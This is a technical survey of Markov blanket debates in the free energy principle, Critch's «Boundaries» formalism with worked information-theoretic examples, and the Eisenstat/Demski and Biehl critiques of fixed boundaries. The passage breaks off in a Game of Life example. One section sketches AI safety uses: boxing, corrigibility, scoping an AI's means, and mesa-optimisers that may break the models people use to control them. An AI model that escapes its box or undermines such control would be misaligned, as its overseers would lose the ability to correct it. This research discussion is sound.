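Most of the published dispute concerns steady-state blankets in linear systems, which four matrices are enough to describe. The entry $J_{uv}$ is the direct influence of variable $v$ on the rate of change of $u$. The matrix $H$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and $H_{uv}$ is zero exactly when $u$ and $v$ are independent given all the other variables. With a matrix $\Gamma$ for the strength of the noise, they are related by

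$$J=(Q-\Gamma)H.$$

$Q$ describes the circulating part of the motion, called solenoidal flow. At equilibrium $Q$ is zero, and if the noise sources are also independent, missing influences (zeros in $J$) match conditional independences (zeros in $H$). Away from equilibrium, $Q$ can make an entry of $J$ combine several entries of $H$, so a zero in one need not match a zero in the other. The question is whether the missing influences in Friston's equations still produce the zero in $H$ that a blanket requires.

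Biehl and colleagues answered no in a critique first circulated in 2020. They gave a four-variable linear system that has all of Friston's missing influences but no steady-state blanket. The matrix they report gives a correlation of about 0.15 between inside and outside, conditional on the boundary. They also found that when one coupling varies and the other stays fixed, systems of this form have a blanket only at a few isolated values. Their converse example has a blanket even though the outside and inside influence each other directly, because they tuned the coupling between them to about $-0.08$ so that the dependence cancels. The two examples prove that neither condition implies the other, but they don't show how often real systems satisfy both.

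Friston and colleagues accepted this in their reply and restricted the free energy principle to systems that satisfy both conditions. They then described a class of such systems in which no circulation links the active and internal states to the sensory and external ones. In these systems, active states are also conditionally independent of external states, and sensory states are conditionally independent of internal states. These assumptions imply the required gaps in $J$. But the blanket is among the assumptions, so the derivation doesn't show that a system with limited contact will have one.

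Another drawback of the restriction is that active states can influence external states directly only if there is circulation between external and sensory states. Biehl and colleagues had proved a related result. If no circulation links the external, boundary and internal states, the four kinds of state form a chain in which sensory states don't directly influence internal states and active states don't directly influence external states. They doubted that the labels "sensory" and "active" would still make sense. Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case that may be common where forces are short-range, as in a bacterium. A warehouse robot doesn't fit the chain, because its wheels push directly on the floor.

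Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the two conditions hold together. They studied linear systems with equal noise and weak couplings, and expanded $H$ in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, Friston's missing influences do give a blanket. To second order, for noise of strength $\varsigma^2$ and one variable of each kind, the entry linking outside and inside is

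$$H_{\text{out,in}}\approx-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\big(C_{\text{out,sens}}\,C_{\text{in,sens}}+C_{\text{out,act}}\,C_{\text{in,act}}\big),$$

where $C_{uv}$ is the coupling from $v$ to $u$. The leak appears when the same boundary state acts on both sides, which Friston's equations allow.

The two terms cancel only for particular values. They can also vanish because of how the states are connected, as in a one-way loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back. The three-variable chain behaves this way, since its leak shrinks with the fourth power of the coupling. At stronger couplings, the leak generally returns unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues object that such symmetry rules out the one-sided exchanges of matter and energy by which organisms keep their insides different from their surroundings.

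Two of their other results concern the argument that a system with a Markov blanket performs inference. In many linear systems, the most likely internal state can be mapped to the most likely external state even when there is no blanket, so the mapping isn't evidence of a blanket. They also showed that the average of a system's rates of change, which the free energy argument describes, differs from the rate of change of its average state. In their simulations, a state that followed the average of the rates drifted away from the true state, even with very little noise.

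Linear systems are a narrow test, but sparse connections also fail to guarantee a steady-state blanket in some nonlinear systems. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) found this in a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard example of chaos) and in a network of interacting spins kept away from equilibrium.

### Exact conditions and large systems

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when missing influences do produce a blanket, for systems whose long-run distribution is Gaussian. In the linear case, suppose the inside has no direct influence on the outside. The two are then conditionally independent if and only if

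$$\sum_{i\neq\text{out}}Q_{\text{out},i}\,H_{i,\text{in}}=0.$$

In the three-variable chain, this sum is not zero. The values are $Q_{sb}=-\frac12$, $Q_{sz}=-\frac14$, $H_{bz}=-\frac{48}{109}$ and $H_{zz}=\frac{80}{109}$, so the two terms are $\frac{24}{109}$ and $-\frac{20}{109}$. They nearly cancel, but their sum is $H_{sz}=\frac{4}{109}$, and a blanket would require $H_{sz}=0$.

Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that limited contact does not in general give a blanket, but suggest that large systems may be different. If each variable interacts with only a few others, both $Q$ and $H$ may consist mostly of zeros. Two long lists that are mostly zeros will rarely have nonzero entries in the same places, so every term in the sum will probably vanish. The mathematics is correct, but $H$ is the table of conditional dependencies, so assuming that it is mostly zeros assumes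 much of the conclusion. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether the assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like.

They also examined the sparse coupling conjecture, which Friston and others proposed in 2021. According to the conjecture, in a generic class of systems two variables are conditionally independent whenever at least one of them doesn't directly influence the other. This can't hold for every system. In the chain, the crate influences the sensor and the sensor doesn't influence the crate, yet $H_{sb}$ is $-\frac{46}{109}$ rather than zero. Heins and Da Costa verified the conjecture for the class in Friston's reply, assuming a blanket between inside and outside. For nonlinear systems, they added the condition that the circulation between two states depends only on those two states.

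Supporters have made a stronger claim for large systems. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) reports that Dalton Sakthivadivel proved the conjecture, and that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning they may leak. A "blanket index", which measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, tends to zero as the system grows. Ramstead and colleagues use these results to answer Aguilera and colleagues, arguing that blankets are rare only in small systems.

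A result about typical large systems doesn't show whether a particular boundary is a Markov blanket. If we add a thousand unconnected variables to the chain, the system is large and sparse, but the covariance of $s$ and $z$ given $b$ is still $-\frac1{24}$. For a real agent, someone would have to measure how much the inside and outside still depend on each other given the boundary.

A purely structural argument cannot avoid the measurement either. In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) characterized every conditional independence that missing influences alone guarantee in a steady state. They allow nonlinear dynamics but require independent noise on every variable and a system that settles into a unique long-run distribution. The only guaranteed independences are those that follow from pairs of variables with no common ancestor, where a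 variable's ancestors are itself and every variable that influences it, directly or through others.

In the chain, $s$ is an ancestor of all three variables, so the theorem guarantees no independence. More generally, if the boundary contains everything that is neither inside nor outside, the theorem guarantees independence only when no path in this graph connects the two sides, even through the boundary. Any boundary that transmits influence from one side to the other creates such a path. Boege and colleagues prove that, for every pattern of influence that creates such a path, some linear system with equal noise violates the blanket condition. Particular systems with the same pattern, such as the symmetric chain, can still satisfy it.

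Beck and Ramstead, who work with paths, concede that a steady-state blanket is "rarely realized, even in systems that have actual blanket structure".

### A test on self-replicating spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the steady-state condition on chemical spots that look more like organisms. The spots form in the Gray–Scott model, which describes two chemicals that diffuse and react on a surface. A substrate is fed in at a constant rate, and an activator converts it into more activator. For some settings, the activator forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. All contact in the model is local, so if short-range forces produced blankets, these spots should have them.

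Pearson collected about 96,000 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long simulation. The inside was the average activator level in a spot's core, the outside was the average level in a ring around it, and the boundary was the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge. The mutual information between inside and outside was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) without conditioning and 0.130 nats, or 73% higher, after conditioning on the flows. Diffusive flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so it is a common effect of both, like the boundary that follows a sum. A linear analysis had suggested the opposite, that the flows removed 38% of the shared variance.

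Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge worked better, but lowered the dependence only to 0.061 nats. Using averages for the inside and outside can't explain the remaining dependence, since averaging each separately can hide a dependence between them but can't create one. Pearson notes, however, that the test covers only single instants, and that a blanket may more naturally concern history.

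A thicker boundary succeeded. When Pearson conditioned on the flows and on averages of both chemicals in a band around the spot, the dependence between the core and the field beyond the band fell from 0.173 nats with no band to at most 0.005 nats with a band about one spot radius wide. Pearson also measured disks of the same size where there was no spot. A band two-thirds as wide was enough to screen these disks from the field beyond it, so in this model a patch without a spot also has a blanket.

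## Critch's definition of a living system's boundary

Screening off doesn't distinguish living things from everything else, since even the patches without a spot in Pearson's simulation had blankets. Andrew Critch's definition adds two requirements. It measures the information that gets past a boundary at each time step, totaling the inward and outward flows separately, and it requires the system to act in a way that maintains the boundary. Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

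### A gap in bargaining theory

Critch gives the definition in a 2022 series of posts. In the index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, Critch plans to start with an idea missing from the foundations of game theory, then cover problems in the effective altruism movement, and end with AI alignment and the risk of human extinction.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, starts with bargaining. Standard theories of bargaining need a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. John Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. Suppose two people can share \$100 if they agree, and each values money in proportion to its amount. If both get nothing when talks fail, they split the money evenly. If the first person can threaten the second with a \$40 loss when talks fail, the product becomes $x(140-x)$, where $x$ is the first person's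 share. This is largest at $x=70$, so the first person gets \$70.

The predicted bargain depends on which threats count, and utility theory doesn't settle that. It doesn't fix a zero point either, because adding a constant to someone's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged. Critch proposes using boundaries to settle both questions. If two people can each go home, where nobody can reach them, each has a fallback that doesn't depend on what happened during the talks. The protection might come from a physical barrier, an existing custom, or a custom that both would have accepted before knowing which side they would be on.

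Boundaries can serve this purpose only if others can recognise them without asking the system what it wants. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. In a comment, Jan Kulveit objected that Friston and researchers studying self-maintaining systems had understood the importance of boundaries long before. Critch agreed but replied that the idea had not properly reached fields built on utility, such as economics and game theory.

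The second post applies the idea to social life. It argues that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, sometimes get into trouble by ignoring boundaries such as the one between work and private life. Neither post defines a boundary mathematically.

### Four clauses and four factors

The mathematics comes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which defines a living system by four clauses:

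- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary that approximately separates its viscera, or inside, from the rest of the world, in the causal sense.
- (c) The boundary divides into active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
- (d) The boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties, including this one.

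For clause (a), Critch models the world as a Markov chain. $W$ is the set of possible world states, each specified in full detail. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. Together with a starting distribution, it determines $\phi$, a probability distribution over complete histories. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that either would make the concept useless.

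The world state then has to split into factors:

$$W \cong V\times B\times E,\qquad B\cong A\times P.$$

Here $V$ is the viscera, $B$ the boundary, $E$ the environment, and $A$ and $P$ the active and passive parts of the boundary. The symbol $\cong$ means that world states correspond one-to-one with combinations of factor states.

This condition is demanding. A world with 17 possible states can't satisfy it in any useful way, because 17 is prime and all but one of the factors would have only a single state. Physical constraints can also violate it. Suppose a robot's gripper position is an action, and the reading of a sensor that always shows the exact position is a perception. Then no world state matches the combination "gripper open, sensor reads closed".

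The factors don't have to be regions of space. In a world of two lamps, for example, the first factor could be whether lamp 1 is on, and the second could be whether the two lamps are in different states. Each of the four possible world states has a unique pair of values, but the second factor isn't located in either lamp. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, distinguishes dividing a set of objects into an inside and an outside from factoring the set of possible states. Every division of objects gives a factorization of states, but the lamp example shows that some factorizations don't come from a division of objects.

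Garrabrant prefers to start from states because a gene, a meme or an algorithm has no predefined set of objects to divide. Critch agreed with the distinction but asked to keep the word "boundary" for both, so that it could cover social boundaries, and Garrabrant accepted.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Clause (b) rules out the four direct influences that are missing from Friston's equations of motion: those of the environment on the viscera and active boundary, and those of the viscera on the environment and passive boundary. Critch expects real systems to violate the rule slightly, and measures the violation in bits:

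$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Infil}(\phi)&=\mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\\
\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi)&=\mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line concerns a prediction of the next state of the viscera and active boundary from the system's own current state. Infiltration is how much observing the environment would improve that prediction. Exfiltration is how much observing the viscera would improve a prediction of the next state of the passive boundary and environment. "Agg" stands for a way of combining the values at different times, such as an average or a maximum.

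*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives examples of infiltration and exfiltration. A virus that enters the body in ways the person can't control is infiltration, whereas light that reaches the brain through the eyes is ordinary perception. Reading a person's mind directly would be exfiltration, whereas speech is ordinary action.

The formula for infiltration treats $V_{t+1}$ and $A_{t+1}$ as a pair because they can carry information about $E_t$ together even when neither does alone. Suppose the next memory bit is a fresh coin flip, and the next action is 1 exactly when that bit differs from $E_t$. The memory and the action are each independent of $E_t$, but together they determine it, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

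A leaking memory bit illustrates the measure. Let $E$ and $P$ be independent fair bits, drawn afresh at each step. The next viscera state $V'$ copies $P$ with probability $1-q$ and $E$ with probability $q$. The rest of the system can be ignored. Let $h(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ be the binary entropy, which is the uncertainty in bits about whether an event of probability $x$ occurs.

Someone who knows only $P$ will see $V'$ differ from it with probability $q/2$, because the leak has to occur and $E$ has to disagree with $P$. That leaves an uncertainty of $h(q/2)$. Someone who also knows $E$ has no uncertainty in the half of cases where the two bits agree, and an uncertainty of $h(q)$ in the other half. The infiltration is the difference:

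$$I(V';E\mid P)=h(q/2)-\tfrac12 h(q).$$

This is zero when $q=0$, about 0.052 bits when $q=0.1$, about 0.31 when $q=0.5$, and 1 bit when $q=1$.

The number of bits depends on $\phi$ as well as the mechanism. If $P$ is a sensor whose reading differs from $E$ only one time in ten, the same 10% leak gives about 0.034 bits.

A plain Markov blanket is symmetric, since exchanging the inside and the outside leaves the condition unchanged. Garrabrant had thought of boundaries in this symmetric way, and credited Critch's post with showing how much the direction matters. Suppose nothing outside a robot can influence its memory, but a faulty display sometimes reveals it. If $V$ and $A$ are independent fair bits, and $E'$ copies $V$ one time in ten and $A$ otherwise, then exfiltration is 0.052 bits and infiltration is zero.

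The two measures cover only one time step, so the robot with the shuttered camera has zero infiltration even though it lacks a steady-state blanket. The chain of crate, sensor and memory also has zero infiltration if we model its motion in short steps and ignore what happens within each step.

### What the measures depend on and what they miss

The choice of aggregation function, "Agg", can greatly change the measured infiltration. If a robot runs for 1,000 steps and has a single leak of 1 bit, its average infiltration is 0.001 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. The maximum seems more useful for a bacterium whose membrane bursts once.

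The length of a time step matters even more. Suppose the sensor copies the environment at one step and the memory copies the sensor at the next, with no leak. If we treat two steps as one, the environment at the start determines the memory at the end, and the starting state of the sensor carries no information about it. If the environment is a uniformly random bit, infiltration rises from zero to 1 bit, although the robot is the same. Critch thinks a parameter for time resolution can wait. The example suggests that it belongs in the definition, since "directly" only has meaning relative to a step length.

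One commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* found a related effect when modelling two communicating agents. A message has to go from the first agent's active boundary to the second's passive boundary, and the reply has to go from the second's active boundary to the first's passive boundary, so neither agent can get a reply within one step.

Zero leakage in both directions also doesn't rule out noise that the inside and outside share. Suppose that at every step one coin flip sets both $V'$ and $E'$. The current environment doesn't help to predict $V'$, and the current viscera don't help to predict $E'$, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. But the inside and outside match perfectly at every step, and no history of the boundary explains why. Critch's causal diagram would exclude the coin, because it contains no common cause of that kind, but the two measures can't detect it. A third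 quantity would:

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,(P_{t+1},E_{t+1})\mid V_t,A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

If all three quantities are zero and the starting state meets the same condition as for Friston's four-part boundary, the boundary is a path blanket by the same argument.

Writers on active inference have also begun to treat Markov blankets as a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes conditional independence as a quantity $\rho$ that varies from place to place. It concludes that the free energy principle applies only where $\rho$ is below 1, because perfect independence would leave nothing to infer from. Critch's measures don't lead to that conclusion, because a robot with an accurate sensor and no leaks has zero infiltration even though its memory carries information about the obstacle, all of which arrived through $P$.

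### Active, passive or both

Critch defines the active boundary, $A$, as the features that the viscera primarily control, and the passive boundary, $P$, as those that the environment primarily controls. In the comments, Garrabrant objected to this division. He proposed defining $A$ as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and $P$ as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together, $A$ and $P$ would cover the boundary, but they could overlap.

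For the robot that halts when its battery is flat or an obstacle blocks the aisle, we can assume that the battery is part of the viscera and that a flat battery and an obstacle each have probability 1/2. If we call the halt active, the obstacle's effect on it counts as infiltration. The obstacle makes no difference when the battery is flat, but determines whether the robot halts when the battery is charged, so infiltration is 0.5 bits. If we call the halt passive, the battery's effect on it counts as exfiltration, which is also 0.5 bits by the same reasoning. On Garrabrant's proposal, the halt would belong to both the active and passive parts.

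Critch replied that the definition already allows an active feature to be slightly passive and a passive one slightly active. Given a list of fine-grained features of the boundary, one could use the Shapley value to decide how much the viscera and the environment control each feature. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It credits each contributor with the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Each feature then goes to whichever side controls it more, so $A$ and $P$ cover the boundary without overlapping.

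Critch doesn't say how to measure control. Suppose we measure it as the number of bits of information that each side provides about the feature's next state. In the example above, the battery and the obstacle each get about 0.41 bits of credit, so they tie. If obstacles appear only one time in ten, the battery gets about 0.83 bits and the obstacle 0.16, so the halt counts as active. Infiltration is then about 0.23 bits, whereas calling the halt passive would have given 0.9 bits of exfiltration. An advantage of Shapley's rule is that it always gives the smaller leak under this measure when a single feature responds to two contributors.

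But the example also supports Garrabrant's doubts. If the warehouse fills up with obstacles and the company fits a better battery, the halt counts as a perception instead of an action, even though the wiring that produces it hasn't changed. Garrabrant accepted that a definition can force a clean split, but he doubted that the resulting categories are natural, since some features seem to respond to both sides or to neither. He called the equation $B=A\times P$ "especially unrealistic".

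*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* simplifies Critch's diagram by replacing the split with a single undivided boundary. The halt then causes no leak, but a boundary that responds to both sides is generally not a path blanket. If $A$ and $P$ are instead allowed to overlap, every feature in the overlap has the same problem. Critch's two-way split at least treats shared control as a leak that can be quantified. Garrabrant's further objections, about time and about whether the boundary belongs to both agent and environment, concern the framework as a whole more than this split.

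### The decision rule

Clause (d) asks for a decision-making process, which Critch describes in very general terms. A decision rule $r$ is any function that takes the current state of the viscera and boundary and returns probabilities for the next state of the viscera and active boundary:

$$r: V\times A\times P\to\Delta(V\times A),$$

where $\Delta$ means "probability distributions over". Such a rule might update beliefs in response to $P$, store them in the viscera, and pick an action that does well by some measure. It might also be a neural network, with a different rule for each setting of the network's weights. The clause restricts only what goes into the rule and what comes out. The true probabilities of the next viscera and active boundary may depend on $E$ as well, so a decision rule can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero.

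Conversely, a situation rule takes $A$, $P$ and $E$ and returns probabilities for the next states of the passive boundary and environment. It describes how the world responds to the system's actions without using the system's internal state, and it can be exact only if exfiltration is zero.

Description error measures how badly a decision rule predicts what the system does. Critch offers two possible measures, and requires only that the error be zero exactly when the rule matches the true probabilities. One measure is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the rule's. With this choice, the error at a single time step splits into two parts:

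$$
\text{error}=I\big((V',A');E\mid V,A,P\big)+\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big[\Pr(V',A'\mid V,A,P)\,\|\,r(V',A'\mid V,A,P)\big].
$$

The first part is the infiltration at that step. The second is zero for the best possible decision rule, so infiltration is exactly that rule's error in describing the system. Critch states only the special case that zero error at every step implies zero infiltration.

In the leaking-bit example with $q=0.1$, the best rule is "copy $P$ with probability 0.95", which has an error of 0.052 bits. The rule "copy $P$ with probability 0.9" has an error of 0.076 bits. The rule "always copy $P$" has an infinite error, because it assigns zero probability to something that happens one time in twenty. Critch's other measure, the average Wasserstein distance, is based on how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If 0 and 1 are one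 unit apart, "always copy $P$" has a Wasserstein error of only 0.05.

A low description error doesn't mean the system decides well. A robot that always turns left is easy to describe, even if turning left is a poor way to get around a warehouse.

### Self-perpetuation

Critch combines the description error over a period, again with an average or a maximum, and calls a rule a good fit for the period if the combined error is small. When a rule fits well, infiltration can't have been large, so the boundary stayed mostly intact. The system also can't have done anything that made the rule much less accurate later, so in Critch's phrase it "makes sufficiently self-preserving choices".

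A system can make a rule less accurate even though the laws of the world never change, because its behaviour affects which states the world visits. Suppose a robot follows the rule "return to the charger when the battery is low, and otherwise respond to the sensor". As long as it does so, it stays in states where the rule describes it well. If it wanders off and its battery runs out, nobody maintains it and damp gets into the circuits. The memory's next state then depends on the damp, which the rule doesn't account for, so the error rises.

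The same condition applied to the situation rule requires the environment to stay hospitable, which Critch likens to having a niche. The organism survives only if both rules keep working. Critch includes self-perpetuation because systems that make decisions to perpetuate themselves last longer, so there are more of them for us to notice.

The weakness of clause (d) is that a rule can also describe a system that has stopped. The robot's rule could be extended with "when the battery is flat, do nothing and keep the memory as it is". If the robot then ran down in a dry corner, the extended rule would remain accurate for years, so the robot would satisfy clause (d) even though it had shut down for good.

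### Whether a rock passes

A rock seems to be an even clearer case. We can divide it into a core $V$, an inner shell $A$ and an outer shell $P$, with the air and ground as $E$, and take each state to be a temperature. Over a short time step, each layer's next temperature depends on its own temperature and those of its immediate neighbours, plus a little independent noise.

None of the four forbidden influences exists in this model of a rock, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero. The labels fit reasonably well, because the inner shell mostly follows a large core and the outer shell mostly follows the weather. The model also has a perfect decision rule, which moves the temperatures of the core and inner shell towards those of their neighbours. This rule stays perfect until the rock erodes, and a bacterium would struggle to keep a decision rule perfect for that long.

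A rock therefore meets the definition, unless "decision-making" means more than it does in Critch's mathematics. Requiring the rule to respond to the passive boundary would not exclude the rock, because its inner shell warms up when its outer shell does. A stricter reading could instead require the rule to optimise something, but Critch deliberately avoids that requirement because many organisms don't optimise.

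A test by intervention would be a more promising addition. A bacterium's boundary soon fails if someone stops its ion pumps, whereas a rock would stay in one piece even if someone could stop heat from flowing within it. The phrase "self-preserving choices" suggests comparing what the system does with what would happen if it did something else. Description error doesn't include this comparison, because Critch calculates it only along the histories that $\phi$ makes likely. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* comes closer by describing humans as agents that are "actively minimizing that leakage", but it doesn't turn the idea into a formula.

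The mathematics has a second gap of the same kind, because it determines which way signals cross a boundary only after someone has specified which side is the inside. Exchanging $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ turns infiltration into exfiltration and the decision rule into the situation rule. So if a robot's situation rule keeps working, everything outside the robot satisfies the formal conditions for a living system, with the robot as its environment.

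Commenters on *Boundaries vs Frames* described Critch's concept as a necessary condition for finding an agent in a system, which seems right. They also said that a theory of agents or boundaries shouldn't apply to a world in thermal equilibrium. This is an extra requirement, because a rock at the same temperature as the ground meets the formal conditions as easily as any other rock.

### Three disagreements with active inference

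After finishing a second draft, Critch came across a 2022 textbook on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which contains an almost identical diagram. Critch found this encouraging, but thought the book made a crucial mistake in treating living systems as minimisers of free energy.

Critch first objects that many organisms are better described as satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough and then stop. Supporters of active inference could answer that they describe behaviour and don't claim that organisms search for a minimum. The drawback is that the same description then fits pendulum clocks. Critch's own decision rule covers both satisficers and optimisers.

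The second objection is that assuming energy minimisation overlooks bargains by which organisms save energy and spend it on other goals. The objection seems to confuse variational free energy with physical energy.

The third objection concerns why organisms exist. Critch thinks the more likely reason is that they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, rather than that they minimise surprise to their models of the world. These can differ, since an animal that moves to a new continent meets many surprises but may still make decisions perfectly well. However, Friston defines surprise relative to the states a system usually occupies, while Critch defines self-perpetuation relative to a rule that someone has chosen to describe the system, and a rock does well by both definitions.

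Critch also has a moral purpose that active inference lacks. Critch wants a concept that could support a norm of respecting boundaries, while allowing crossings that the system's own decision rule permits, and doubts that minimising surprise can support such a norm.

### Eight problems in AI alignment

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, applies the idea to eight AI safety problems. Confining an AI to a "box" means setting up a boundary, which Critch advises defining by information flow, without reference to anyone's preferences. A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, opens its own boundary to its developers without interfering with their ability to decide on corrections. Preference plasticity, the fact that people's preferences change, raises the question of when people should let others influence them, and Critch looks for hints in how embryonic cells open channels to one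 another. Mild optimisation means knowing when the work is enough, which will often mean enough to keep some living system going. Impact regularisation means penalising side effects, which often consist in breaking into another system. An AI that pursues consequences without limit may use any means, so Critch proposes giving it a scope as well as a goal, like an electrician who may repair your thermostat but may not use it to send emails from your account. Mesa-optimisers are learned models that themselves optimise for something, and Critch expects them to break the simplified pictures of the world that people rely on to control them, unless they respect those pictures as boundaries. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, and Critch suggests that the active boundary is the part of the world to change when imagining them.

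These are sketches, as Critch acknowledges, and none of them calculates infiltration or exfiltration for an actual system. The last one also fits poorly with the earlier definition. Critch discusses a game between identical twins who always make the same choice, and argues that no Markov blanket can make one twin fully independent of an environment that contains the other. But if each twin decides only from its own viscera and boundary, the other twin adds nothing to the prediction, and infiltration is zero. The twins match because they started out alike, as two warehouse robots running the same software do, and infiltration and exfiltration don't measure that initial similarity.

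## Agents that move, grow and disappear

So far, we have treated the warehouse robot's sensor and memory as fixed variables, even though the robot drives around. This works if we describe the robot by its parts. If we instead describe the world by places, as in the Game of Life, the robot occupies different variables at different times, so a boundary made of fixed variables no longer separates it from its environment once it moves.

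### A robot at a junction

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that attempts to use Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents are doomed. The argument represents the world as a Bayes net. If each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, then a Markov blanket, its inside and its outside are each a set of these variables. We choose these sets once for the whole model, before we know any values. But the path of almost any agent depends on what it senses, so which variables it occupies depends on how things turn out. No fixed set can therefore contain all of the agent and nothing else.

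Suppose the robot is in the middle of three cells. A lamp shows red or green with equal probability, and the robot moves left on red and right on green. Each cell at each time is a variable with the value "robot" or "empty".

| Time | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | robot | empty |
| 1, if the lamp was red | robot | empty | empty |
| 1, if the lamp was green | empty | empty | robot |

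At time 0, we can draw the line around the middle cell. At time 1, no line works. If we include only the left cell, we miss the robot half the time, and if we include both the left and right cells, one is always empty. After ten moves of one cell each, the robot could be in any of 11 cells, so a set that is certain to contain it also contains ten empty ones.

Watching which way the robot goes wouldn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the variables' values. Demski points out that once we know every value, there is nothing left to learn, so any set of variables is trivially a blanket.

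Demski had made the same point earlier, in a conversation about a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* summarises the conversation and adds that three other alignment researchers disagreed with him. The argument doesn't rely on conditional independence, so it applies to any definition that picks out a fixed set of places. It doesn't count against such a definition when the agent stays still or moves along a predictable path.

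One possible solution is to build a model with a single variable for the agent at each moment, wherever it is. Demski objects that we could build such a model only if we had already identified the agent, so the approach could be called circular.

### Variables that follow the agent

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Eisenstat's argument works only against "structural" Markov blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a graph in two. The general definition requires only a random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, and a random variable can be any function of what happens in the world. Demski's example is the temperature of an animal's skin, wherever the skin is, which has a value whether the grasshopper hops left or right.

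Wentworth had said much the same in a September 2023 comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, though he admitted he had no full answer to how such variables should track a moving object. Another commenter there argued that physics treats position as a property of an object, so when the grasshopper hops, its properties change but its boundary doesn't. The post's author asked how an AI system would locate those properties.

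Movement alone doesn't prevent an agent from fitting Critch's definition, because Critch's factors don't have to be regions of space. Suppose a circular aisle has five cells. One holds a robot, whose memory bit is 0 or 1, and each of the others is either empty or holds a crate. That gives $5\times2\times2^4=160$ possible states. We can describe each state by the memory bit, the robot's position, and the contents of the other four cells, listed clockwise from the robot. Each description matches exactly one state, so the memory bit is a proper factor of the world, and the 80 combinations of position and contents form its environment.

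The position makes a steady-state blanket less likely, because it depends on past turns that the memory may also store. A path blanket can still hold, as with the shuttered camera.

Demski accepted Wentworth's reply and marked the post "no longer endorsed", but still wanted a boundary to have causal direction, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. In Eisenstat's net, the arrows between variables represent causes, but new variables defined on top of the net don't come with arrows.

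The circular aisle shows why this loss matters. To find out what the robot's position causes, we would set that position directly and leave everything else alone. But the list of cells starts from the robot, so moving the robot while keeping the list the same would move every crate around the aisle with it. If we use a description that makes the robot's inside easy to follow, we can therefore get the wrong answer about what would happen if someone pushed the robot.

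Wentworth also suggested an objection to the reply. Presumably, we can't know which variable is the blanket unless we have already found the agent. Wentworth thought this showed that the simplest setup lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since we can know that skin temperature and lighting belong to the blanket without knowing where the skin is. That seems right, but we would still need some way of recognising skin.

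### Two gliders and one grid

The memory bit in the circular aisle is well defined only because the aisle always contains exactly one robot. With two identical robots, "the robot's memory" could mean either memory, and with no robot it has no value. Biehl's 2024 workshop note, *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, uses this kind of problem to argue against fixed factorizations.

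The note is about patterns in the Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Biehl is interested in gliders partly because of AI safety. Proofs about how living things and AI systems interact need realistic models of both, and both exist only for a time, during which they may move or grow. Biehl considers gliders and similar patterns the closest known analogues of living things and AI systems in precisely defined systems.

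The naive way to separate a glider from its surroundings uses two Moore machines. A Moore machine has an internal state, an output that depends only on that state, and a rule that gives its next state from its current state and its input. Let the glider have state $v$ and output $\alpha(v)$, its action. Let the rest of the grid have state $e$ and output $\beta(e)$, the glider's perception. Each machine's output is the other's input, so the next states are

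$$v'=\nu(\beta(e),v),\qquad e'=\eta(e,\alpha(v)),$$

where $\nu$ and $\eta$ are the two update rules. For this to be a description of the Game of Life, each state of the whole grid must correspond to exactly one pair $(v,e)$, and updating the pair must match updating the grid. There would then be a function $f$ that takes any grid state and returns the state of the glider.

Biehl argues that no such function exists, because one grid state can contain two different stages of what would be the same glider. Here is an example, with live cells marked `#`:

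```
. # . . . . .
. . # . . . .
# # # . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . # . #
. . . . . # #
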